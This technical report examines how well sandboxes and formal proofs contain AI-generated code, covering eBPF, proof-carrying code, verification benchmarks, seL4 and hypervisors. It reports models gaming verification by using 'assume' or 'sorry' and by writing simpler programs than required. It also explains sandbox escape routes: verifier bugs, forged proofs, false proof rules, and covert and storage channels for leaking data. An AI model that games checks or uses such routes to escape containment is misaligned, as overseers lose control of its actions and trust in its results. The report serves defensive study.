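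Vishwanathan and colleagues found a general test for impossible paths. Suppose one record allows the values 7 to 9 and another allows only 4, 5, 12 and 13. The ranges overlap, so comparing their ends doesn't reveal the contradiction. The test starts at 7, which isn't in the second set, and jumps to the next member of that set, 12. Since 12 is greater than 9, the two records have no value in common, so the verifier can abandon the path. The jump takes the same small number of operations however large the set is. Vishwanathan and colleagues proved this operation correct, and Linux has adopted it.

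The loop and the random choices in their budget tests were on impossible paths too. With the full test, the verifier needed only 10 instructions for each of those programs, and it also accepted five safe programs that the standard version rejected. On 5,563 configurations from two existing test suites, it took 1.48% longer on average than the standard version and reached the same verdict every time. Most programs in those suites already pass, so these results don't measure how often the change helps.

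Developers have often adapted their programs to the verifier before anyone measures them. *VEP* (2025) reports that programs often need repeated changes before they pass, and *Did you know?* mentions that Cilium's developers regularly adjust their code for this reason. Nobody can therefore estimate how often the verifier rejects safe code from published programs alone. In *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, a set of proposed changes to Linux, Sun (2025) collected 512 programs that the verifier rejected. Sun's system could approve 403 of them (79%) by letting the kernel accept proofs from outside when the verifier got stuck. This suggests that many rejections are avoidable, but it doesn't show how common they are, because the sample included only rejected programs.

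### Unsafe programs that the verifier approves

A mistake in tracking values can be much more serious than a false rejection. Suppose the verifier wrongly records that a register always holds 0, when an attacker can make it hold 1. The attacker's program multiplies the register by 5,000 and adds the result to a pointer. The verifier calculates that the pointer hasn't moved, so it approves a write through the pointer. When the program runs, the write lands 5,000 bytes away, in kernel memory.

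In 2021, developers fixed one such fault, CVE-2021-3490, in which the verifier computed wrong limits for the lower 32 bits of a register after operations such as AND and OR. Attackers could use the fault to read and write outside the permitted memory and run their own code in the kernel.

Researchers have responded by trying to prove that the tracking is correct. For each arithmetic operation, a tool named Agni tries to prove that if the real inputs are in the recorded sets, the real result is in the set that the verifier computes. It translates the relevant part of the kernel's C code into logical formulas and uses a solver to search for a counterexample. Vishwanathan and colleagues report that these proofs extend to Linux 7.1-rc1, a test version from 2026, and Cai and colleagues note that Agni is now part of the automatic tests for changes to the verifier. Other work focuses on single operations.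 *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) describes a new method for multiplying numbers with unknown bits, which Linux has used since version 6.18.

Agni's proofs cover only the tracking of values. The verifier could still approve an unsafe program because of a mistake in pruning, and the compiler could still turn a safe program into unsafe machine code. Agni's theorem about branches is also limited to values that a register can have. An impossible path has no such values, so the theorem holds there whatever the verifier does. The verifier could therefore satisfy the theorem and still reject Cilium's valid programs.

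Making the verifier more precise can also introduce new bugs, because it usually means adding code that the kernel must trust. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the proof checker of Sun's system and showed that a forged proof could make the kernel accept an unsafe program. They wrote a replacement that runs 1.3 times as fast inside the kernel, and proved it correct.

By default, many Linux distributions now let only privileged users load eBPF programs. On these systems, the verifier still protects the kernel from privileged users' mistakes, but an ordinary user with hostile code can't submit it to the verifier.

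## Can the AI that writes the code also prove it safe?

Sun's proposed change to eBPF lets someone outside the kernel supply a proof when the verifier gets stuck. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) described a more general version of this idea, called proof-carrying code, and *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) set out more of the theory. The consumer, who wants to run a program, publishes a policy in advance. The producer, whom nobody has to trust, writes the program and a proof that it obeys the policy. The consumer then checks the proof with a small proof checker.

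### A program and its proof

Suppose a host stores twelve monthly totals in cells a to a + 11, and a program may read those cells and no others. The host starts the program with a month number k, which can be any whole number from 0 up. The program looks up the following month:

```
j = k + 1
if j > 11: stop
read cell a + j
```

The policy includes a precondition, which is what the host promises about the start of the run. Here it is "k is at least 0, and for every i from 0 to 11, the program may read cell a + i". The policy also fixes the rules of proof and a method for turning any program into a logical condition. That method works backwards from the last line:

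1. The read is safe if the program may read cell a + j.
2. The program reaches the read only if j is at most 11. The condition becomes "if j ≤ 11, the program may read cell a + j".
3. The first line sets j to k + 1. The condition becomes "if k + 1 ≤ 11, the program may read cell a + (k + 1)".

The producer has to prove that this follows from the precondition for every k. Four steps are enough:

| Step | Statement | Reason |
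|---|---|---|
| 1 | k ≥ 0 | Precondition |
| 2 | k + 1 ≥ 0 | Arithmetic, from step 1 |
| 3 | k + 1 ≤ 11 | Assumption, from the "if" in the condition |
| 4 | The program may read cell a + (k + 1) | Precondition with i = k + 1, using steps 2 and 3 |

The consumer recomputes the condition from the code it received, then checks each step of the proof against the rules. If an attacker changes the 11 in the code to 12, the condition changes too, and the old proof no longer fits it. Necula and Lee point out that tampering can go undetected only if the altered program still obeys the policy, so the consumer doesn't need a digital signature or any other evidence of where the code came from.

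They tested the method on packet filters, small programs that run inside the kernel and select which network packets an application receives. Checking a proof took between 0.78 and 2.35 milliseconds. The filters then ran without safety checks, about 25% faster than filters protected by software fault isolation. For one filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking the proof after about 28,000 packets, or roughly half a minute of traffic on the network they measured.

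### Finding a proof and checking one

A checker examines each step of a proof once, so if each step takes a limited amount of work, the total time is proportional to the proof's length. The checking time for Necula and Lee's four filters fits this pattern, at roughly 2 microseconds per byte of code and proof. But in the full version of the logical language they used, checking takes exponential time in the worst case, so Necula defined a smaller fragment that avoids the problem.

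Finding a proof is harder than checking one because the prover must choose a rule at every step, and the number of possible sequences of rules grows exponentially with their length. In the example, the only real choice is to set i to k + 1. A program with a loop also needs an invariant, and Necula considered finding invariants the main difficulty. Necula and Lee's prover took 5 to 10 seconds per filter, thousands of times as long as the check. It sometimes got stuck until a programmer added another fact about arithmetic, such as that a number greater than 0 is at least 0.

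Necula doubted in 1997 that such provers would handle programs of realistic size, and hoped that compilers would produce the proofs instead. Language models could also produce them, for example by guessing the invariants. If a guess is wrong, the checker rejects the proof and the model can try again, so the operator doesn't have to read the proof or trust the model. Because the model also writes the program, it can write one that is easy to prove safe.

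### How well models do it

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models could write a program and its proof from a formal specification. They call this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding" from a description in ordinary language. Their benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny is a programming language whose verifier passes logical conditions to a solver, and Verus does the same for Rust programs. In Lean, a person or model writes the proof with some help from automatic tools, and a small program called the kernel checks it. Each model normally had five attempts at a task and received the error messages from failed attempts.

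| Language | Specifications | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The success rates cover only tasks that passed quality checks and leave out a large group of Lean tasks with weaker specifications. Bursuc and colleagues' headline figures are in the last column, but the column before it is more relevant to an operator who uses one model.

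Newer models have overtaken these results. VeriContest, a benchmark from May 2026, has 1,007 programming-contest problems in Rust, each with a specification and a working solution. The best model its developers tested, GPT-5.5, wrote an acceptable Verus proof at the first attempt for 13.95% of problems. In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs for all 1,007. The researchers' software translates the Rust code and its specification into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 then proves the resulting 1,325 theorems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

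The two results aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each problem, while Opus 5.5 could experiment in Lean and submit up to 40 versions, though 71% of its proofs passed on the first submission. Serbanuta and colleagues were also testing their own company's product. But when they gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, it failed on only one, so much of the difference is probably due to the newer model. Cheaper models can also prove most of the theorems. In a second run, GPT-6 Luna proved 1,146 of them and Opus 5.5 proved the rest, at a recorded cost of $0.48 per proof.

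Larger programs are still difficult. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write both the code and the proofs for 43 projects based on real software, with 2,705 specifications. The best agent completed 27 projects, and ten were not completed by any agent. Agents sometimes made the task easier by writing a simpler program than the original, but on harder projects their rewrites broke proofs elsewhere.

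The sales program is closer in size to a contest problem than to one of these projects. However, a typical Python script calls large libraries to read files and draw charts. A proof about the script would need either a precise description of what those libraries do or a sandbox that enforces the policy regardless of what they do.

### The right answer or a safe run

These benchmarks require more than safety, because each task has its own specification of the correct result. Writing that specification is hard. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable one from a description 48.31% of the time, and produced a specification, program and proof together only 5.29% of the time. For the sales program, someone would have to decide whether refunds reduce a month's total and whether a month without sales should appear in the chart. If the model makes those decisions, it can put the same misunderstanding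 into both the specification and the program, and the proof will show only that the two agree.

A sandbox policy avoids this work because one specification serves every program. Experts can spend weeks on it, and the model never has to write or change it. For the sales program, the policy could attach a condition to each function the host supplies. The program could call the function that sends data only if it had not read `sales.csv`, and it could write files only to paths that stay inside `out`. The version that names its chart after a customer would then have no valid proof.

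Proof-carrying code can handle such conditions. Necula and Lee suggest a policy that requires a program to acquire a lock before writing and release it before finishing. A 10-second limit is harder to handle because their mathematical model of the processor leaves out timing.

A proof of safety can also cover much less than a proof of correctness. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method that generates Python programs by way of Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the answers to one set of simple problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs included no formal claim about their final result. Only 1.9% referred to a separate definition of what the result should be. The example in the prompt also lacked a claim about the final result, so Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people score these systems, not the method.

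Such a proof gives almost no evidence that a program does its task. But Dafny still checks by default that loops end and that array accesses stay within bounds, which are the kind of facts a sandbox policy needs. An operator would want to know how often a model can prove that everyday scripts obey one fixed policy, but none of these benchmarks measures that.

An operator with a good monitor can enforce many such policies without proof, and few users would wait 3.4 minutes for permission to run a 10-second script. Proof makes more sense for a program that will run thousands of times, since the producer has to prove it safe only once. Proof may also be worth the wait if stopping the program halfway would do damage, or if the policy concerns information flow, which a monitor can't enforce exactly.

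### What can go wrong with a valid proof

A specification may omit something important. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result isn't negative, a program that always returns 0 can be proved to meet it, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. Their system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification, yet 11.48% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark and 14.82% failed on another. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak.

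One way to find such gaps is to test whether the specification accepts wrong answers. Ye and colleagues also let agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that the reference code is wrong, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. A fixed policy needs this scrutiny only once, but if it omits a harm, every program that runs under it can cause that harm.

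A producer can also prove any program safe by adding a false assumption, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a false statement. Dafny's `assume` command accepts a statement without proof, and Lean's `sorry` placeholder stands in for a missing proof. Both are useful for unfinished work, but Bursuc and colleagues had to block models from using them to pass.

Other assumptions are easier to justify but still add to what the consumer has to trust. For example, Lean users can accept the result of a compiled calculation without having the kernel check it. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), an agent based on Claude Opus 5 solved 100 tasks under a benchmark's own rules, but only 96 when proofs with disallowed axioms were excluded. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the number fell from 100 to 88.

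The consumer can defend against this by controlling everything except the proof. Serbanuta and colleagues accept a proof only if the theorem matches the original byte for byte and the proof depends on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Ye and colleagues also check whether the author has attached a second implementation to a function. Lean allows this, so the code that runs may differ from the code in the proof.

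The checker itself may be faulty. Necula and Lee's was only about five pages of C, but the consumer also has to trust the rules of proof and the method that produces the condition. Suppose the rules include "k is always less than k + 1", which is true of whole numbers but false on a machine with 64-bit registers. A producer could then submit this program:

```
if k + 1 > 11: stop
read cell a + k
```

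By the false rule, k is less than k + 1, which is at most 11, so the checker applies its rules correctly and approves the read. But if k is the largest number a register can hold, k + 1 wraps around to 0 and the program passes the test. The address wraps around too, so the program reads the cell just before the table.

Necula's textbook chapter, *Proof-Carrying Code*, describes a trade-off in which a larger verifier leaves less work for the producer but is harder to trust. One version for Java needed about 150 proof rules. Foundational proof-carrying code makes the verifier as small as possible but requires much more detailed proofs. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in Sun's proof checker for eBPF, which suggests that verifier bugs are a real danger, particularly if a capable model is looking for a way to get its code approved.

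By this standard, the Dafny and Verus results are weaker than they look. Those verifiers normally accept the solver's result without a separate proof that a small checker could examine, so the consumer has to trust a large verifier and a large solver. Lean's kernel is much smaller, which makes the recent progress in Lean more useful for hostile code. But Serbanuta and colleagues' proofs are about a Lean translation of each program, not the Rust code itself. They ran 105 of the translations on 19,555 test cases and found no differences, which is good evidence that the translations match the Rust code but doesn't prove it.

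### Proof beyond the sandbox

Some researchers want to extend this approach from programs to AI systems and everything they do. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that this is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities or better). They claim that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely and define which actions are allowed. Even an AI that nobody understands would then have to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends, much as proof-carrying code requires a proof for each program.

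*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents a broader framework with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a guarantee relative to the model. The framework includes checks during operation as well as proofs in advance. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed outlawing AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as is already done for new drugs. In his own, far more modest example, his group had extracted an addition algorithm from an AI system, rewritten it in Python, and used Dafny to prove that it worked for all numbers.

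Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that the world outside computers rarely allows such proofs. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about starting conditions, and that data is very hard to obtain. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks that many papers overstate what it can do.

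Defenders reply that the limited use of formal methods so far doesn't predict their future use, because AI systems are likely to become much better at mathematics while attackers become more powerful. The VeriContest results support the claim about mathematics, since proofs that once needed an expert now cost about a dollar. But cheaper proofs don't resolve Dickson's main objection, because a better prover can't make a model of the world accurate, even if it can derive more from it. A proof about the effects of a new drug, for example, would still depend on the accuracy of the underlying biology.

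Much of the objection doesn't apply to sandboxed programs. People designed the instruction set and the sandbox's interface, so exact rules can describe both, and the host sets the program's starting state. A rule about which cells or files a program may touch needs no theory of biology or society. The objection still applies if the policy mentions effects outside the computer, such as "the chart must not mislead the user", or depends on physical details that the machine model omits, such as how long an instruction takes.

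## How much of a real sandbox has been proved correct?

Enforcement requires a proof about the sandbox instead of about each generated program. Engineers write the sandbox once and revise it slowly, and one proof covers every program that runs inside it, so the proof can be worth years of work.

It may seem strange that such a proof is possible, since it has to cover programs that no checker can analyse. Suppose a kernel keeps a table of the memory pages that an untrusted program may use, and the policy is that none of the host's pages ever appears in that table. The program can change the table only through system calls, so the proof can treat it as an arbitrary sequence of calls. Two facts are enough, much as with a loop invariant:

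- When the program starts, the table contains none of the host's pages.
- If that is true before a system call, it is true afterwards, whichever call the program makes and whatever values it passes.

The length of this proof depends on the number of system calls, not the number of possible programs, and nobody has to predict which calls a program will make. Between calls, the processor runs the program's instructions directly, so the proof holds only if the processor blocks access to every page that isn't in the table. Every proof about a sandbox includes some assumption of this kind.

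### A kernel small enough to prove

The kernel of an ordinary operating system is far too large for this method. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts mainstream operating systems at tens of millions of lines of code. The seL4 kernel has 10,000 to 12,000 lines. It is a microkernel, so it contains only the functions that need the processor's full privileges. File systems, network software and most device drivers run on top of it as ordinary programs, isolated from one another.

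A program on an seL4 system can use an object only if it has a capability, which is a token that identifies the object and the operations its holder may perform on it. An operator could give the sales program capabilities for its own memory, a service that supplies the contents of `sales.csv`, and another service that saves files in `out`. If the operator provides no capability for the network, either directly or through one of those services, the program can't send anything over it.

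The central proof about seL4 concerns functional correctness. Researchers wrote a precise specification of every kernel operation and proved that the C code behaves only as the specification describes. They finished the proof on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. It rules out buffer overflows, null-pointer errors and other classes of programming error in the code it covers.

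Correct code can still implement a bad specification, so the researchers also proved security properties of the specification itself. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes three. Integrity means a program can't change data without authorisation, confidentiality means it can't learn another program's information without authorisation, and availability means it can't interfere with other programs' access to resources. These theorems hold only if the system is set up suitably. For instance, integrity fails if the operator gives two supposedly isolated programs write access to each other, and confidentiality holds only between groups of programs that run in separate time slots.

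*The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, also reports a proof that the compiled code matches the C source on 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors. On those processors, nobody has to trust the compiler, which is hundreds of thousands of lines long.

Heiser reports that the first functional correctness proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. The effort rises with the square of the specification's size, so a kernel with a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work. At that rate, proving even a modest general-purpose kernel would take more than a thousand person-years.

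### Memory and time under seL4

Some of seL4's guarantees concern resources. Gao and colleagues found that a program on Linux can make the kernel do work that doesn't count towards the program's limit. seL4 prevents the equivalent problem with memory by keeping no spare memory of its own. For the kernel to create something for a program, such as a new thread, the program has to supply the memory from its own allocation, so it can exhaust only that allocation.

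The proofs have only recently covered control of processor time. MCS, an optional version of seL4, lets an operator give a program a strict time budget, such as 2 microseconds in every 10. It also lets the time a service spends on a request count against the budget of the program that made the request. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of seL4's verification, finished the functional correctness proof of MCS for RISC-V in June 2026 and is adapting it to 64-bit Arm. In March, Heiser had expected this verification to take until 2027.

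A budget is more useful if the kernel's own operations take a predictable amount of time, so researchers have also worked out upper limits on how long those operations can take. Their original analysis went out of date when Arm stopped publishing how long each instruction takes, and Heiser reports that they have redone it for open-source RISC-V processors.

### What the proofs take for granted

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the theorems hold. The main ones are:

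- About 340 lines of Arm assembly code are correct. They mostly handle entry to and exit from the kernel and direct access to the hardware. Other processor families need a similar amount.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in a valid starting state.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- No device overwrites the kernel's memory.
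- For confidentiality, the model includes every channel through which information can flow. The Foundation states openly that this is false, because the model leaves out timing.

The condition about devices is needed because network cards and disk controllers often use direct memory access (DMA), which lets them read and write memory without going through the processor's page checks. A faulty driver could make a network card write incoming data over the kernel. The seL4 Foundation therefore requires a separate proof for any driver that controls such a device. Many machines have a unit called an IOMMU that restricts which memory a device can reach, but the Foundation's *Verified Configurations* notes that none of the verified versions takes it into account.

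The proofs also cover only particular versions of seL4 on particular processors. The most complete set is for a 32-bit Arm board. Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in August 2026. For 64-bit x86 processors, which many cloud servers use, the Foundation lists only a proof of functional correctness, which doesn't cover the features for running virtual machines.

These proofs all cover a single processor core. Engineers are working on a proof for a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core. Until that is finished, an operator who wanted the full guarantee would have to leave most of a server's cores idle. The time slots needed for confidentiality also used to have to stay fixed for as long as the system ran. A version released in 2026 lets the system load new schedules while it is running, which would suit a service that runs different kinds of program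 at different times.

### Verified hypervisors

Two projects have proved important parts of a hypervisor.

Researchers at Columbia University built SeKVM by splitting Linux's KVM in two. A core of about 3,800 lines controls access to each virtual machine's memory and registers. The rest of KVM and Linux runs outside the core and must go through it for any operation that touches this data. The proof covers the core running on several processor cores at once and shows that virtual machines' data stays confidential and unaltered even if an attacker controls everything outside the core.

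SeKVM guarantees that a hostile program in one virtual machine can't read or change another's data, even if it exploits a bug to take over the unverified part of Linux. The program could still stop other virtual machines from running. The guarantee is therefore narrower than the one Columbia Engineering (2021) announced, which was a mathematical guarantee of the security of virtual machines in the cloud.

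Amazon Web Services made a similar division in its own hypervisor. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) announced a small component that sits beneath the company's main hypervisor and controls the page tables that separate virtual machines. The main hypervisor still decides which machines to create and when to run them, but it can no longer directly access their contents. The component has been generally available to customers since June 2026 on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor.

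A proof, unlike a monitor, can compare as many runs as necessary, and the proof of confidentiality compares pairs of states. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates this with two simple machines that each have a public register and a private one. Both public registers hold 0, while the private registers hold 0 and 1, so an observer who sees only the public registers can't tell the machines apart. If a program then sets the public register to 1 whenever the private one is 1, the observer can tell them apart and learns what the private registers hold. Amazon's engineers proved that no step the theorem covers lets an observer distinguish two states that looked the same before it, except where the specification permits information to leave.

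Mulligan wrote in December 2025 that the component behaves as specified "for all operations". In the summary of a 2026 conference talk, Chong, Dockins and colleagues wrote more specifically that the proof covers the operations that manage virtual machines and their power states, various utilities, and a subset of the code that handles memory faults and similar events. The management of PCI devices, such as network cards, and the component that delivers interrupts to virtual machines had not yet been covered. Between the two accounts, the proof grew from about 260,000 lines to 330,000.

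Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, adds that the proof assumes a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. seL4 assumes less about its compiler on the processors where its machine code has been checked. Amazon has published the general tools it used and plans to let third parties inspect the component's source code and proofs. Until that happens, outsiders have to rely largely on Amazon's account of what it has proved.

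The theorem is also about the boundary between virtual machines that Amazon rents out. If an AI company rents one and runs a hundred generated programs in containers inside it, the proof doesn't cover the barriers between those containers.

### WebAssembly compilers

A compiler that omits one address check can undo everything that WebAssembly's validator established. Researchers have dealt with this in two ways.

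One approach is to verify the compiler itself. A team at Carnegie Mellon University wrote vWasm, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output stays inside the sandbox for every WebAssembly program it accepts. They didn't prove that the output computes the same results as the original program. A compiler bug could therefore make the sales program add up the wrong column, but it couldn't let the program write to the host's memory. Isolation depends on the proof that the output stays inside the sandbox, which is much easier than proving that its results are correct.

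The other way is to distrust the compiler and check its output each time, as Native Client did. VeriWasm, from a group that included researchers at the University of California San Diego and engineers at the cloud company Fastly, checks x86 machine code compiled from WebAssembly. It approves the code only if it can establish that every memory access and jump stays within the permitted limits. The group proved that the checking method is sound, but not that their implementation is free of bugs. They built VeriWasm for the Lucet compiler, which Fastly has since replaced, and a new compiler can produce code patterns that the checker doesn't recognise.

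Neither system covers the functions that a program uses to access files and the network. These functions run outside the sandbox with the host's privileges, and most of the sales program's policy depends on them. If the function that opens files accepts the path `out/../notes`, the program can write outside `out` without leaving its own block of memory. A later research system, WaVe, addressed part of this gap with a runtime whose file and network functions have machine-checked proofs.

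### Firecracker, gVisor and ordinary containers

No comparable proof exists for the sandboxes that most generated code runs in.

Firecracker comes closest to being proved correct, because Amazon's engineers check selected parts of it with Kani, a bounded model checker for Rust. They used Kani on the code that receives disk and network requests from a microVM, and on the rate limiter, which restricts how much data a microVM can transfer. Kani found a rounding error in the rate limiter that allowed slightly more traffic than the operator had set.

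These checks can prove a function correct for all the inputs they cover, but they cover only a small share of Firecracker's code and none of KVM or the host's Linux kernel.

gVisor has no proof of isolation. Its developers rely on a smaller interface to the host, on continuous fuzzing, and on Go, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. Such a language removes a common source of sandbox escapes, but a program can access memory correctly and still make a wrong decision. Sondhi, Zhang and colleagues treat the two problems separately in their work on a hypervisor in Rust, where they look beyond memory bugs to whether the hypervisor keeps its compartments apart. A kernel could, for example, calculate a file path without any memory error and open a file that the program wasn't supposed to reach.

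Containers have the least assurance. Their isolation depends on the whole Linux kernel, which nobody has proved keeps containers apart. Researchers have proved only small pieces of it correct, such as the eBPF verifier's arithmetic. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs in every 1,000 lines of code, which would imply tens of thousands of bugs in tens of millions of lines. Most of them are probably harmless or in drivers that a given machine never loads, but an attacker in a container can call the kernel directly and needs only one exploitable bug to escape.

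| Sandbox | Software that must work | What the proof covers | Configuration | Main assumptions or gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 10,000 to 12,000 lines, plus drivers that use DMA | Code matches its specification; integrity and confidentiality | One core; Arm and RISC-V (on x86, functional correctness only) | Hardware, assembly and boot code; timing |
| SeKVM | Core of about 3,800 lines | Confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines' data | Arm, several cores | Hardware model; no guarantee that machines keep running |
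| Nitro Isolation Engine | A small Rust component | Correctness, confidentiality and integrity for core operations | Graviton5 servers | Rust compiler and hardware; PCI devices not yet covered |
| vWasm | Runtime and host functions | Compiled code stays in the sandbox | 64-bit x86 | Processor model and proof checker |
| VeriWasm | Checker, runtime and host functions | Each approved program stays in the sandbox | 64-bit x86 code from Lucet | Checker has no implementation bugs |
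| Firecracker | About 50,000 lines, plus KVM and Linux | Selected functions only, checked with Kani | Chosen functions in isolation | KVM and Linux |
| gVisor | Its own kernel, the Go runtime and host Linux | No proof of isolation | None | Relies on language, small interface and testing |
| Linux container | Linux kernel | No proof of isolation | None | Relies on review and testing |

### When the theorem is true and the sandbox fails

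A theorem about a sandbox shows that the policy holds if the machine behaves like the model and the operator sets the system up as specified. If either condition is false, the theorem is still correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy holds.

Code that has been proved correct can still be unsafe if the proof uses a wrong model of the hardware. Suppose a hypervisor erases a page of memory that one virtual machine used, then marks it as free so that another processor core can give it to a new virtual machine. In a simple model, these two changes reach every core in order, so the new machine always receives an empty page. On real Arm processors, the "free" mark may reach another core before the erasure does, unless the code includes an instruction that enforces the order. Without that instruction, the code could be proved correct in the simple model and still let the new machine read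 the old one's data. The Columbia team's first proof of SeKVM used a model in which memory operations happen in order, and the team later published a method for extending such proofs to Arm's actual behaviour.

seL4 has had real failures of this kind. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a fault on 32-bit Arm that let a program with certain capabilities crash the entire system by requesting cache maintenance for memory that was no longer mapped. It affected every earlier version, including the verified ones, because the proofs simply assume that cache maintenance works. The same release fixed an error in how the kernel saved one processor register when it switched between programs, which the proofs also take for granted.

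A proof may also not cover the configuration in use. Version 16.0.0 of seL4 fixed a fault in its x86 virtual machine support that let attackers run their own code inside the kernel. Nobody had verified that configuration, so the fault did not contradict any theorem. An operator who had read only that seL4 was "formally verified" could easily have used that configuration.

Even a correct configuration protects only what the kernel controls. The service that saves the sales program's files in `out` is an ordinary program running on seL4, with permission to write to the disk. If it mishandles a path, the sales program can overwrite a file outside `out` even though every theorem about seL4 still holds. Anjana Rajan makes the general point in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that each component may behave as proven while the whole system remains unpredictable.

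One response is to make those services small enough to verify too. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, divides its functions into isolated modules, most with fewer than 500 lines of code in one example system. Its driver for one network controller has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. Heiser expects a comprehensive verification of LionsOS by 2027. However, LionsOS is meant for devices with a fixed purpose. Someone who wants to run arbitrary Python scripts with the usual libraries would probably still run Linux in a virtual machine on top of it.

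The proofs are still useful despite these failures. The Foundation reports no functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009, but it has found defects in every category of code that the proofs leave out. The developers aren't neutral, but they publish the defects they find, and those are consistent with the Foundation's report.

### What a clean test record is worth

Operators of unverified sandboxes have to rely on testing. Suppose a tester runs n programs in a sandbox and none escapes. If each run has the same probability p of an escape, independently of the others, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability equal to 5%:

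(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 runs without an escape, the tester can therefore put the escape rate below about 0.3%. At that rate, a service that runs a million programs a day would still have 3,000 escapes a day. To lower the bound to one escape a day, the tester would need three million runs without an escape.

The calculation also requires the runs to be independent and to resemble later use. A thousand attempts by the same model at the same task may all try the same few ideas, in which case they provide less evidence than a thousand independent runs would.

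A deliberate attacker violates the second requirement. Suppose a sandbox fails only when a program passes one particular 64-bit number to a system call. Three million random tests have less than one chance in a trillion of finding that number, and the true escape rate for random programs is close to zero. An attacker who finds the number in the source code escapes on the first attempt. The 3/n bound was correct for random programs, but it doesn't apply to a program whose author was looking for the fault.

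Contests with real attackers are better evidence, but they have the same limit. In 2021, the US research agency DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to take over a drone that ran seL4, and nobody succeeded. This shows only that the people who tried didn't find a way in during the time they had. Fuzzing also improves on random tests, because it uses the results of earlier inputs to choose new ones, but it can't prove that no bad input remains.

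Testing and proof work well together. The Foundation cites a study that used about six years of processor time to test CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. The researchers never found its latest version producing wrong code, but they found such errors in every other compiler they tested. seL4's developers still run hundreds of tests for every change, to test code the proofs don't cover and to check that the specification describes what they intended.

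Testers can also use a proof's list of assumptions to decide where to look. For version 17.0.0, seL4's developers audited the parts of verified configurations that the proofs don't cover, and fixed problems in unverified configurations. They credited Anthropic with reporting a number of the issues. An attacker can use the same list to concentrate on the same few thousand lines.

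## What can leave a sandbox that works as designed?

A sandbox can enforce every rule in its policy and still let information out. A program can signal through effects that nobody intended for communication, such as how busy it keeps the processor. It can also do harm through the services and output folder that the operator gave it. Researchers have studied both problems since the early 1970s.

### The confinement problem

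*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, called a service, on private data. Even if the service can't open any of the customer's other files, it may do its job badly or pass the data to its owner. The customer will have evidence of bad results but usually none of a leak. The confinement problem is to run an arbitrary program so that it can't leak data. In the report's example, the service is the sales program, and its "owner" is whoever planted instructions in the spreadsheet.

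Lampson divides the ways out into three classes:

- Storage channels are places that the service can write to and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file.
- Legitimate channels carry information to the owner as part of the arrangement. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, which can hide data in its amount.
- Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For example, the service can change how fast other programs run.

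Storage channels can be hard to recognise. Some systems don't let anyone write to a file while another program has it open. A service with permission only to read can open the file to signal 1 and close it to signal 0, while an accomplice outside keeps trying to write. Lampson proposes moving the reader to a private copy as soon as someone else wants to write, so the writer never notices the reader.

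For the other two classes, Lampson proposed that the customer decide in advance what each channel will carry. The customer could fix the price before the run, and the operating system could slow the program so that its effect on the machine matches a set pattern. This may be very inefficient, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. A less demanding option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

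### Bits per second through a busy processor

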